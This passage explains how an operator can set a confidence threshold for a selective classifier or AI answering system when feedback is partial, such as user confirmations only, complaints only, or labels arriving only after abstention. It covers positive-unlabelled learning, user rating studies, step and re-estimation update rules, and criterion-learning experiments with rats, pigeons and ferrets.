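With answered-only feedback, the operator learns whether each answer given was right, but not necessarily what the right answer was. Wang and Qiao (2024), in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, give the example of a doctor treating cancer who, if a treatment fails, still doesn't know which other one would have worked. Not knowing the right answer makes it harder to train a classifier, but a threshold depends only on whether the answers were right. The operator still has no evidence about questions below the threshold (see "Learning when only answered questions are checked").

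Feedback is correct-only when the learner receives only confirmations of correct answers. A learner that receives every verdict but uses only the favourable ones is in the same position. Under a simple update rule, each kind of feedback moves the threshold in its own direction, as "Moving the threshold after each outcome" explains.

### Labels that arrive only after abstention

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a device that answers easy requests itself and passes hard ones to a more accurate model in the cloud. Feedback arrives only when the device passes a request on, because the cloud model's reply then shows whether the device's own answer would have been right. Similarly, a medical system gets feedback when it orders further tests instead of offering a diagnosis, but not when it offers one.

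If the device abstains only when the score is below 0.8, all its labels come from those questions, and the operator has to guess the error rate above 0.8. The solution is to abstain at random on some of the higher-scoring questions too. The algorithm starts with N candidate rules, such as N different thresholds, and discards any rule that would have answered a labelled question wrongly. When the remaining rules all agree on a question, it follows them. When they disagree, it abstains with probability p to get the label, and otherwise gives an answer that one of them proposes.

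Over T questions, this adds at most about pT abstentions, and the bound on mistakes is proportional to N/p, apart from a logarithmic factor. Setting p to √(N/T) balances the two. The bound on mistakes is loose. With 100 rules and a million questions, p is 1% and there are about 10,000 extra abstentions, but the bound at 95% confidence is still almost 750,000 mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues also give a version for questions drawn from a fixed distribution, where the dependence on N is much weaker.

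They count extra abstentions relative to the best rule that makes no mistakes. In the running example, that rule would abstain on almost everything over a long period. The method suits problems in which some questions have answers that are certain.

### What confirmations alone can establish

Suppose for now that users confirm only correct answers. The system gives 1,000 answers and receives 270 confirmations. The operator then knows one thing:

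accuracy × confirmation rate = 0.27

Suppose users confirm 27% of a system's answers and never confirm a wrong one. The system could be 90% accurate with users confirming 30% of its correct answers, 54% accurate with users confirming half of them, or 27% accurate with users confirming all of them. Selective risk could be anything from 0 to 73%, so the operator can't tell whether the system meets a 10% target. Ten times as many answers would give a more precise estimate of the confirmation rate but wouldn't narrow this range.

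An operator can easily assume one end of this range without noticing. In the running example, counting every unconfirmed answer as wrong gives a risk of 73%, and looking only at the confirmed answers gives a risk of zero. Of the 730 unconfirmed answers, 630 are correct, so a missing confirmation is weak evidence of an error.

Complaints set a lower bound on the risk. If users also make 40 justified complaints, each about a different answer, the risk is at least 4% but could still be as high as 73%.

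### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Machine learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A missing diagnosis may mean that the patient doesn't have the disease or that nobody has checked. Similarly, an unconfirmed answer may be wrong, or the user may not have bothered to confirm it.

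Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, made the problem tractable with one assumption: every positive example has the same chance, c, of receiving a label, whatever its features. For confirmations, this means that users confirm every kind of correct answer equally often. Since wrong answers receive no confirmations, at any score

P(confirmed) = c · P(correct)

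The next table divides the 1,000 answers into four score bands, with c at 30% and counts rounded to whole confirmations.

| Score | Answers | Confirmations | Confirmation rate | Estimated accuracy if c = 30% | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.85 | 250 | 62 | 24.8% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.85–0.90 | 250 | 66 | 26.4% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 250 | 69 | 27.6% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.95–1.00 | 250 | 73 | 29.2% | 97.3% | 97.5% |

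An operator who doesn't know c can still use the confirmation rates to rank the bands by accuracy, and can work out from their ratios that the bottom band is about 85% as accurate as the top one. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would lose 62 of the 270 confirmed answers, and therefore about 23% of the correct answers, but the operator can't tell how many wrong answers it would remove. Bekker and Davis make the same point generally: under this assumption, a learner can estimate what share of the positives a classifier finds, but not what share of its positive predictions are right.

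Accuracy in the top band can't exceed 100%, so c must be at least 29.2%. Overall accuracy is therefore at most 92.5%, and selective risk is at least 7.5%, apart from sampling error.

To find c, the operator needs a group of answers known to be correct, which Bekker and Davis call an anchor set. Suppose the operator checks 200 answers against a reference work, finds them all correct, and sees that users confirmed 60 of them. So c is about 30%, and dividing each confirmation rate by 0.3 gives the estimates in the table. The bottom band has an estimated error rate of 17%, and extrapolating the trend down to a score of 0.8 suggests a marginal error close to the true 20%.

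This takes far more data than checking answers directly. In the bottom band, the operator needs about 14 times as many answers for the same precision. The anchor set matters even more, because an error in c shifts every band at once. If users had confirmed 54 of the 200 known-correct answers instead of 60, a difference well within chance, c would be 27% and the system's estimated accuracy would be 100%. Measuring overall accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 19,000 known-correct answers, even if the count of confirmations were exact.

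Elkan and Noto estimate c without an anchor set. They train a classifier to predict which examples have labels, then average its predictions over the labelled examples. In a test on artificial data, they estimated c at 0.193 from 20 labelled examples, close to the true value of 0.2. But the derivation requires every labelled example to be of a kind that is always positive. Answers grouped by confidence score don't meet that condition, because a fifth of those scored 0.8 are wrong. In the running example, the method would estimate c at 27.1%, which would make the system appear 99.6% accurate instead of 90%.

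Other methods make weaker assumptions but tend to err in the same direction. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), they all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low labelling rate. For confirmations, this means choosing the highest accuracy the data allow, which here is 92.5%. That choice is risky for an operator who wants to limit errors, because the true accuracy may be lower.

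*Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama, 2026) introduces an estimator of calibration error for such data that performs about as well on benchmarks as one with full labels. An operator with only confirmations would still need some outside information about c to use a method like this, because the same confirmations are consistent with both a calibrated score and an overconfident one.

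### When the confirmation rate varies

The counts in the table have another possible explanation. Suppose the score is useless above 0.8, so that all four bands are 90% accurate, and users confirm 27.5% of correct answers in the bottom band, rising to 32.5% in the top one. The expected confirmations are exactly the same, so the counts cannot be used to tell a score that ranks answers well from a difference of five percentage points in how often users confirm correct answers.

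Such variation is likely. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled. For example, doctors more often miss a disease when it has few symptoms, and people are more likely to click on an advertisement that interests them strongly. This pattern preserves the order of the bands but exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose users confirm 36% of the correct answers in the top band but only 24% in the bottom one. The operator will probably build the anchor set from easy questions, because their answers are easiest to verify. The operator will then measure c as 36%, so the bottom band will appear to be 55% accurate instead of 82.5%, and the operator will raise the threshold without good reason.

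Users may also do the opposite and give thanks more often for help with a hard question. If they confirm 28% of the correct answers in the bottom band and 24% in the top one, using easy questions as the anchor set gives an estimated accuracy of 96% for the bottom band, which is too high. The operator may then lower a threshold that is already correct. A larger difference would be noticeable, because if users confirmed 36% of the correct answers in the bottom band, its estimated accuracy would be 124%.

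If the operator knows the confirmation rate for each kind of answer, they can correct for it by weighting each confirmation. A confirmation from a group with a 25% rate counts as four correct answers, and one from a group with a 5% rate counts as twenty. When the rate is low, even a small error in it can greatly change the estimate. If the operator takes a true rate of 4% to be 2%, the estimated number of correct answers doubles. *PUe* (2026), which trains classifiers with such weights, also warns that the bias can become large when the rate used is wrong and close to zero.

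The operator needs a way to obtain the labelling rates. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) uses the fact that the labelling rate is the probability of a label divided by the probability of being positive. An operator with calibrated scores could do the same, but would have little need for confirmations, because Chow's rule sets the threshold directly. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating individual rates by making a new assumption, more general than several earlier ones, about how positives come to be labelled. The operator has to make some assumption, and can't check it using confirmations alone.

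### How selectively people rate AI answers

Users rarely give feedback unless the system asks for it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, they gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users give feedback more often when asked. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 conversations with a cooking and home-repair assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices. The assistant invited users to rate it at the end, and they did so in 16.7% of conversations.

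The people who respond are a selected group. The Alexa ratings were concentrated at one and five stars, which suggests that users with moderate opinions tended to stay silent. Most of the ratings were favourable. By contrast, about 7% of turns typed by the coding assistant's users contained negative sentiment about the previous reply, and about 1% contained positive sentiment. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because developers have to point out a mistake to get a better response but don't need to comment on a good one. An operator therefore can't assume that one product's ratio of praise to complaints applies to another.

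A count of thumbs-down ratings can miss the worst errors. In interface tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful answer, but some first looked for another way to report problems they considered serious, such as a potentially harmful answer. If those reports arrived through a separate form, the count would not include them.

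Whether users object to a reply also depends on whether it agrees with them, not just on whether it is correct. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared replies that disagreed with the user and replies that agreed, using a language model to judge which positions were correct. Users pushed back against 19.3% of the correct disagreements, but only 12.2% of the replies that endorsed a mistaken view. Being wrong raised the rate by about five percentage points in both groups, while disagreeing raised it by about twelve. If confirmations follow the same pattern, a system that learns from them will overestimate its accuracy on questions where it shares the user's mistaken belief.

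Confirmations can also be wrong, although every calculation so far assumes they are right. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) found that people cared about factual accuracy but could not reliably identify it in responses. In the Alexa study, three annotators rated 100 of the conversations from their transcripts. When ratings were reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. The annotators were also stricter, giving an average of 2.7 stars compared with the users' 3.4. These ratings measure satisfaction with a whole conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about the correctness of single answers.

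Once users can confirm wrong answers, 270 confirmations no longer prove that 270 answers were correct. If users confirmed 27% of answers regardless of correctness, the count would fit any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to recover a system's true quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each topic, they have two counts, the number of ratings and the number of positive ones, but three unknowns: the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. In a simulation in which 62.5% of answers were good, the raw share of positive ratings was 26.2%. Most of their models did only slightly better, and one overestimated the share of good answers at 85%. The best model started from assumptions about typical response rates and estimated 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 38%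 to 72%.

That model's success depends on its assumptions being close to the truth, as they were in the simulation. It assumed that about 7% of satisfied users typically respond, and the simulated rates averaged 7%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, its estimate was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the raw share. A feedback dashboard shows positive ratings as a share of all answers, which is accuracy multiplied by the confirmation rate, the same product as the 0.27 above. An operator therefore can't read the typical rates off it, although Morandi and Viswanathan maintain that any dashboard provides them. To separate accuracy from the confirmation rate, someone has to check a sample of the answers that nobody rated.

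## Moving the threshold after each outcome

An operator who has no labelled sample can start with a guessed threshold and adjust it as outcomes arrive. The simplest method, a step rule, lowers the threshold by a small amount a after each correct answer, so the system answers slightly more often, and raises it by b after each wrong one. The threshold stays the same after an abstention because nobody learns whether the withheld answer was right.

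Psychologists have proposed much the same rule for people. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer, 2016) describes earlier models of why people slow down after a mistake. In those models, an error raises the amount of evidence a person requires before the next response, and a correct response lowers it.

### The balance point

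The threshold stops drifting when the upward and downward steps cancel. If the selective risk is R, each answer moves the threshold on average by

bR − a(1 − R)

If the threshold falls by a after each correct answer and rises by b after each wrong one, its average change is zero when the error rate R equals a/(a + b). With a and b in the ratio 1:9, the threshold settles where 10% of the answers are wrong. Scaling both steps by the same factor changes how fast the threshold moves but leaves this error rate the same.

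In the running example, a question leads to a correct answer with probability (1 − t²)/2 and to a wrong one with probability (1 − t)²/2. The expected movement per question is therefore

½(1 − t) · [b(1 − t) − a(1 + t)]

With b = 9a, the bracket is zero at t = 0.8. On average, the threshold rises when it is below 0.8 and falls when it is above, so it returns to 0.8 after a disturbance. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.009, the threshold takes about 1,900 questions to climb from 0.5 to 0.78, then typically varies by about 0.03 to either side of 0.8. Steps ten times larger make the climb ten times faster, but the threshold then varies by about 0.1 to either side.

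The long-run error rate doesn't depend on the scores being uniform or calibrated. Suppose the system gives N answers, of which W are wrong. The total movement of the threshold is bW − a(N − W), and rearranging gives

W/N = a/(a + b) + (final threshold − starting threshold) / ((a + b)N)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of questions. With the smaller steps above, if the threshold is within 0.1 of its starting value after 1,000 answers, the share of wrong answers must be within one percentage point of 10%. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) develops the general theory, in which updates with a constant step size average out to zero if the quantity they adjust stays bounded or grows more slowly than the number of updates. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) uses the same argument, writing each update as the difference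 between two successive values.

A threshold that moves after each outcome keeps its guarantee when the questions change, unlike one certified on a labelled sample. Under the harder mix of questions from the first section, the rule moves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85, as a 10% risk target requires. But the formula constrains only the average over a long run. The system could make many mistakes one month and very few the next, and still average 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues make a similar point with a sequence that keeps jumping from one side of the best value to the other, so that its updates cancel even though it never gets close to that value.

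The threshold also has to stay within the range of the scores. Suppose the questions are so easy that the system gets only 5% wrong when it answers everything. There is then no balance point, and the threshold keeps falling past the lowest score. After 10,000 answers it has dropped by about 5. If the questions then become hard and half the answers are wrong, the system gives about 1,250 answers before the threshold is back among the scores and has any effect. The operator can prevent this by keeping the threshold at or above the lowest possible score. This floor only cancels downward steps, so the formula still gives an upper limit on the error rate.

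Incomplete reporting is harder to deal with, because it moves the balance point. If users confirm a share p of correct answers and complain about a share q of wrong ones, the threshold settles where

R = ap / (ap + bq)

In the previous section's example, users confirmed 30% of the correct answers and complained about 40% of the wrong ones. With steps of 1:9, the selective risk settles at 7.7%, which is lower than the operator intended. If users complained about only 10% of the wrong answers, the risk would settle at 25%, with a threshold of 0.5. The operator couldn't detect the difference from the feedback, because the reported outcomes balance in both cases.

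### Aiming at the marginal error

The basic rule updates on every answer, so it controls the average error. An operator who follows Chow's rule needs to control the marginal error instead, and can do so by updating only on answers that score close to the threshold. The steps should then satisfy b = λa, so that the threshold settles where the error rate of those answers is 1/(1 + λ).

If λ = 4 and the operator uses only answers whose confidence is at most 0.05 above the threshold, the steps balance when 20% of those answers are wrong. This happens at a threshold of 0.775, slightly below the correct value of 0.8, because answers in the band are a little more reliable than those exactly at the threshold. A narrower band reduces this error but leaves fewer outcomes to learn from. With the 0.05 band, only 5% of questions move the threshold, compared with 22.5% if every answer counted.

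Using all the answers with steps of 1:4 would be a worse mistake, because the threshold would then depend on the average error instead of the marginal error, and it would settle at 0.6.

If the questions become harder but the scores stay calibrated, the rule restricted to the band barely moves the threshold, as it should with a cost target.

### When no score reaches the threshold

The expected movement is zero at a second point, t = 1. The system gets feedback only when it answers, and it never answers when its threshold is above every score. The threshold therefore stays there, however good the withheld answers are.

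Large steps make this likely. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.09, a single error at a threshold of 0.91 or higher moves the threshold to the top of the range. Starting from 0.8, the threshold reaches the top after about 2,100 questions on average. With steps a tenth of that size, it would practically never get there by chance.

A single change to the system can have the same effect. Suppose a model update compresses the scores so that the highest is now 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 then blocks every answer, and the step rule can't lower it.

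Robertson (2002), in *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering*, describes this problem in a system that sends users new documents on a topic and learns whether a document was relevant only after sending it. If the threshold is too low, the user gets too many documents and the error quickly becomes obvious. If it is too high, the system sends nothing, and even after a month the operator can't tell whether the threshold is wrong or nothing relevant has appeared. Robertson discusses an earlier method that starts with a low threshold and then raises it, and considers it risky to use an algorithm that can only raise the threshold.

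The operator can cap the threshold below the highest confidence scores, so that the system always answers a few questions. The error guarantee no longer holds if even the most confident answers are wrong too often. Another solution is to deliberately answer some questions that score below the threshold ("Learning when only answered questions are checked").

### Removing half of the rule

With correct-only feedback, the upward step disappears, and the expected movement per question in the running example is

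−a(1 − t²)/2

This is negative at every threshold below 1, so there is no balance point among the scores. Starting at 0.8 with a = 0.001, the threshold falls as follows.

| Questions received | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.69 | 31% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 46% | 23% |
| 1,500 | 0.34 | 66% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 45% |
| 2,200 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

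The threshold falls faster over time, because a lower threshold lets through more answers, and the correct ones lower it further. Meanwhile the feedback appears to improve, as confirmations rise from 18 to 50 per 100 questions. Wrong answers rise from 2 to 50 per 100 questions, but the operator's data doesn't include them.

A smaller step only delays this. Halving the step size *a* doubles the time to about 4,400 questions, and if users confirm 30% of correct answers, it takes about 7,300. The operator could shrink the steps quickly enough to keep their total small, but the threshold would then stop at a point that depends on the starting value and the schedule, not on the error rate.

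A better confidence score doesn't help either. Even if every correct answer scored above every wrong one, each correct answer would still lower the threshold, including after it had passed the point that separates them. (A reward for correct answers with no penalty for wrong ones has a similar effect in training, as "Training language models to abstain" explains.)

If the only feedback is complaints, the downward step disappears instead, and the expected movement is b(1 − t)²/2, which is always upward. With a starting threshold of 0.8 and b = 0.009, coverage falls to 10% after about 1,100 questions, 5% after 3,300 and 1% after 21,000. The rise slows because a stricter system makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake still raises the threshold, and eventually one raises it above every score. An operator who watches only the number of complaints would see steady improvement throughout.

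If labels arrive only after abstention, the operator can lower the threshold by a when a withheld answer proves correct and raise it by b when it proves wrong. The ratio a:b sets the error rate among the *withheld* answers at which these steps balance. At a threshold of 0.8 this error rate is 60%, so the operator would need a ratio of 3:2 to keep the threshold there. With a ratio of 1:9, the threshold would rise until the system answered nothing. To choose the right ratio, the operator has to know in advance how the error rate of withheld answers relates to that of the answers given, and can't learn this from those labels.

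The system's log records every abstention, so feedback on whether the system answered is always complete. If the threshold rises by 4 units after each answer and falls by 1 unit after each abstention, coverage settles at 20%, whether or not the answers are right. This method is a form of quantile tracking, one of the applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss. It suits an operator with a coverage target, but it doesn't measure errors.

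### Criterion learning in psychology

Psychologists have studied step rules since the 1960s, in experiments where a person or an animal decides which of two hard-to-distinguish stimuli is present. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, each stimulus produces a noisy value on an internal scale. The observer gives one response if the value is below a criterion and the other if it is above, so the criterion has the same role as a confidence threshold.

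The theory doesn't specify how observers find their criterion. The Kac-Dorfman-Biderman model, which Dorfman and Biderman developed from an idea of Kac's, adds a step rule. After each trial, the criterion moves by a fixed amount in the direction that makes a correct response more likely and an error less likely. Each of the four combinations of stimulus and response has its own step size, and a researcher can set any of them to zero.

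*Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reviews what happens when the criterion moves after only some outcomes. If it moves only after errors, it has a stationary distribution, meaning that it keeps fluctuating around a fixed position. If it moves only after correct responses, and each makes the same response more likely in future, it has no stationary distribution and moves further and further out until the observer always gives the same response.

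The errors-only version is stable because its two kinds of error move the criterion in opposite directions. When a listener is trying to detect a faint tone, saying "yes" too readily leads to frequent false alarms, which raise the criterion, while saying "no" too readily leads to frequent misses, which lower it. If both errors move the criterion by the same amount, it settles where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. The listener then says "yes" exactly as often as there is a tone, a pattern known as probability matching.

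Learning from correct responses has the opposite effect. A criterion that favours "yes" leads to more correct "yes" responses and fewer correct "no" responses, so most steps move it further towards "yes". There is still a criterion at which the steps balance, but even a small departure from it grows.

The running example shows both patterns if someone also checks the withheld answers. Abstaining then counts as correct if the withheld answer is wrong, and as an error otherwise. The table gives the threshold's expected movement per question for equal steps of size s, first with feedback on abstentions and then without it.

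| Outcomes that move the threshold | With feedback on abstentions | Without feedback on abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors: up after a wrong answer, down after withholding a correct one | s(½ − t): settles at 0.5 | s(1 − t)²/2: always up |
| Correct responses, reinforced: down after a correct answer, up after withholding a wrong one | s(t − ½): runs away from 0.5 in either direction | −s(1 − t²)/2: always down |
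| Correct responses, opposed: up after a correct answer, down after withholding a wrong one | s(½ − t): settles at 0.5 | s(1 − t²)/2: always up |

With feedback on abstentions, the threshold can settle even if it moves only after errors, rising after a wrong answer and falling after a withheld correct answer. If the two steps are unequal, it can settle somewhere other than 0.5. For it to settle at 0.8, the upward step must be 16 times the downward step.

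A system usually can't find out that it wrongly abstained. Without that feedback, the only visible errors are wrong answers, and each one raises the threshold. The stability that psychologists found therefore doesn't carry over to such a system. In their experiments, both responses had consequences, and an observer who wrongly said "no" could find out about it.

A rule like the one in the table's last row can work, even though each correct response makes the same response less likely. Mill, Alves-Pinto and Sumner (2014) show this by calculation and simulation in *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task*. They moved the criterion up after a correct "yes" and down after a correct "no", and left it unchanged after errors. The criterion settled into a symmetrical distribution around the position with the fewest errors. When they reversed the direction, so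 that each correct response made the same response more likely, the model became unstable.

The criterion's distribution was wider than with steps after errors only, because most responses near the best criterion are correct, so the criterion moves more often. Similarly, in the running example, three quarters of the system's decisions are correct at a threshold of 0.5, so steps after correct decisions are three times as frequent as steps after errors, and the threshold's spread is about 1.7 times as wide.

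A threshold learned from correct answers alone can be stable, but only if correct abstentions count as correct answers. If the operator instead raised the threshold after every confirmed answer and never checked abstentions, the system would answer less and less often.

### Experiments with rats, pigeons and ferrets

Animals appear to learn a good deal from rewarded responses, but they don't normally end up giving the same response every time. Researchers have therefore looked for what keeps their criteria stable.

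In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) trained four rats to sort sounds into low and high by poking their noses into one of two ports. Four pigeons sorted shades of grey by pecking one of two keys. Correct responses earned water or food. Across seven conditions, the researchers varied which stimuli they presented, how often each appeared, and how often a correct response earned a reward. The rats did around 500 trials per session and usually stayed in each condition for ten sessions.

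The researchers then measured how the last few outcomes affected the rats' next choice. A reward on the previous trial had an average weight of 0.43 in favour of repeating the response. A missing reward had a weight of −0.08, about a fifth as large. They suggest this may be because correct responses often went unrewarded in some conditions, which made a missing reward weak evidence of a mistake. An operator who receives only confirmations has the same difficulty interpreting unconfirmed answers.

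Even so, the rats moved their criteria towards the positions that would earn the most, and collected about 97% of the rewards possible given their hearing. A model that moved the criterion by the same amount after every reward fitted their choices poorly, but the fit improved greatly when the step size depended on the stimulus. In that version, a reward for a stimulus near the category boundary moved the criterion more than a reward for an easy one, which resembles the rule that updates a threshold only on scores close to it. The pigeons' results were similar.

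Koß and colleagues solved the problem of stability in another way. In their model, too, only rewarded responses move the criterion, but the size of the step depends on where the criterion is. If c is its distance from neutral in the direction that favours response 1, a reward for response 1 moves it further out by

Δ / (1 + e^(c/s))

where Δ is the largest possible step and s measures the animal's sensitivity to reward. A reward for response 2 moves it back by Δ / (1 + e^(−c/s)). At neutral, both steps are half of Δ. At c = s, the outward step is 27% of Δ and the inward step is 73%. Rewards for the favoured response become more frequent as the criterion moves out, but each counts for less. Koß and colleagues prove that for sensitivities below 1, which is the usual finding in animals, the steps balance at a single stable point.

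They tested the model on four rats that had to distinguish two bursts of noise. Both bursts were equally common, and each rat's pair was hard enough that the rat chose correctly about 80% of the time. The chance of a reward for a correct response was always 50% on one side and varied between 10% and 90% on the other. The rats spent five daily sessions in each condition, with a median of 551 trials per session. The model fitted their choices better than two earlier ones, and simulated rats that followed it behaved much like the real ones. The model didn't reproduce one rat's tendency to overshoot just after a change in the rewards.

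Varying the step size in this way would not fix a confidence threshold that moves only after correct answers. Shrinking the steps as the threshold fell would slow its fall, but no outcome would raise it again. The rats, by contrast, had a second response that also earned rewards.

Ferrets behaved differently in a study by Mill and colleagues. Five of them listened for a tone in noise and licked one spout if they heard it and another if they didn't, earning a few drops of water for each correct response. For two of the ferrets, the researchers alternated short blocks of easy and hard trials, and the animals' readiness to report a tone changed within a trial or two of each switch. The researchers then fitted a model with a separate step for each of the four outcomes.

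In all six data sets, the largest shift towards "yes" came after a missed tone, as expected. But in five of the six, the largest shift towards "no" came after a correct "yes", not after a false alarm. These ferrets moved their criteria away from a response that had just earned them water. For one ferret, the moving criterion correctly predicted 4,840 of 6,559 decisions, compared with 4,372 for a fixed one.

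These shifts are weak evidence that the ferrets were acting strategically. During training, and in some of the later sessions, the ferrets had to repeat any trial they got wrong, so switching to the other response after a mistake was always the right choice. Mill and colleagues accept that this probably influenced how the animals responded. But the repeated trials don't readily explain the shift after a correct "yes", and they should also have encouraged shifts after false alarms, which were small.

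People don't seem to rely on simple steps either, at least when they learn the right answer every time. In *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017) asked ten observers to sort tilted ellipses into two categories, and in another task to set the dividing line, or criterion, themselves. One of their models moved the criterion only after errors. Another placed it between running averages of each category's examples, with more weight on recent ones. When the categories stayed fixed, the averaging model was the best or joint best for eight observers in the sorting task and six in the other, compared with four and three for the errors-only model. Averaging past examples is closer to a re-estimation rule, the subject of the next section.

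### The pull towards a resting value

The models for rats and ferrets share another feature. After a trial, the criterion also moves part of the way back to a resting position. De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues note that without this pull, a criterion that moves only after rewards quickly drifts to infinity. With it, the criterion settles at a distance from neutral of

(step size / pull) × (rewards per trial for response 1 − rewards per trial for response 2)

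In one of their illustrations, the step is 0.04 and the pull removes 1% of the criterion's distance from neutral on each trial, so the first factor is 4. If response 1 earned a reward on 50% of trials and response 2 on 25%, the criterion would settle 1 unit from neutral.

In Mill and colleagues' full model, the pull toward the resting position was far stronger. On each trial, it removed 89% of the criterion's distance from that position for one of the two ferrets in the alternating blocks and 85% for the other. A simpler model, in which the criterion depended only on the resting position and the last outcome, fitted almost as well. Mill and colleagues suggest that a resting position makes sense for an animal that hears a limited range of sounds in its life, because it preserves a sensible default.

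An operator can add the same pull to a confidence threshold. After every question, including those on which the system abstains, the threshold moves a fraction k of the way towards a resting value t₀. If the only other movement is a step of a after each correct answer, the threshold in the running example settles where

k(t₀ − t) = a(1 − t²)/2

The threshold no longer falls to zero, and it can't get stuck above every score as long as the resting value is below the highest score. But the error rate depends on the operator's choice of t₀ and k. These are the results for a = 0.001.

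| Resting value t₀ | Pull k | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 45% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 63% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 11% | 5.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 22% | 11% |

With a weak pull toward the resting value, the threshold settles well below it. An operator who wants a threshold of 0.8 has to set the resting value at 0.98. Working out that 0.98 requires knowing how often the system will be right, which the operator was supposed to learn from the feedback. With a strong pull, the threshold stays close to the resting value and correct answers hardly affect it.

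The settling point also depends on factors unrelated to errors, such as how often users confirm correct answers. Suppose the operator uses the settings in the table's first row, and users then start confirming only half of the correct answers. The downward movement weakens, so the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and coverage drops from 20% to 4%, although the system is as accurate as before.

De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues found a version of this problem in their rat experiments. Their formula implies that halving all the rewards would halve the criterion's distance from neutral. But when they cut rewards from 87% of trials to 44%, the rats' criteria settled at about the same values. They therefore changed the model so that the pull acts only on rewarded trials, which makes the settling point depend on each response's share of the rewards instead of the total number. This version fitted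 the data best for both rats and pigeons.

Applied to a threshold with correct-only feedback, the same change removes the dependence on how often users confirm answers. It also removes the learning. Every correct answer now lowers the threshold by a and pulls it a fraction k of the way towards t₀, so the threshold settles at

t₀ − a/k

With t₀ = 0.9, a = 0.001 and k = 0.01, the threshold settles at 0.8, regardless of the questions, the scores or the error rate. The rats' criteria could adapt because the two responses competed for a share of the rewards. A system that receives feedback only on correct answers has one source of reward, so that source's share is always 100%.

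Even when the operator learns whether every answer was correct, a pull keeps the rule from settling at its intended risk. The full step rule with a = 0.001 and b = 0.009 settles at a threshold of 0.8, where the risk is 10%. With an added pull of 0.001 towards 0.5, it settles at about 0.68, and 16% of the answers are wrong. More feedback doesn't correct this, because the pull never fades.

A statistical prior can have a less lasting effect. Robertson stabilises early estimates of how a score relates to relevance by adding a few imaginary documents to the real ones. The imaginary documents matter less as feedback on real ones accumulates. This works because Robertson's system receives feedback on irrelevant documents as well as relevant ones. If it received feedback only on relevant ones, a fading prior would only delay the drift, and a permanent one would keep the threshold dependent on the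 operator's initial guess. A pull toward a resting value is therefore most useful when the operator has good reason to trust that value, for example because it came from a labelled sample.

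## Recomputing the threshold from accumulated correct answers

Under a re-estimation rule, the operator keeps a list of the answers that proved correct, with their scores, and periodically sets the threshold so that 90% of the listed answers score above it. This looks more careful than a step rule, because each new threshold depends on many answers at once. It also works better when users often give no feedback. If they confirm 30% of correct answers at every score, the list is shorter, but the score that separates its lowest tenth from the rest stays about the same.

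But the list contains only answers the system gave, so each threshold determines the data the operator uses to compute the next one.

### Losing a tenth in every round

Suppose the system in the running example receives 1,000 questions per round and starts by answering all of them. About 500 answers are correct. The operator sets the threshold at 0.316, and 50 of the correct answers score below it. In the next round the system releases only 450 correct answers, all scoring above 0.316. The rule treats these 450 as if they were all the correct answers and raises the threshold to 0.436 to cut off the lowest 45.

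If the operator recomputes the threshold using only the correct answers from the latest round, each round discards a tenth of those that were left. After n rounds, the system releases a fraction 0.9ⁿ of its correct answers. In the running example, a threshold of t keeps a fraction 1 − t² of them, so the threshold after n rounds is √(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Rounds | Correct answers still released | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
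|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.32 | 68% | 34% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.44 | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.52 | 48% | 24% |
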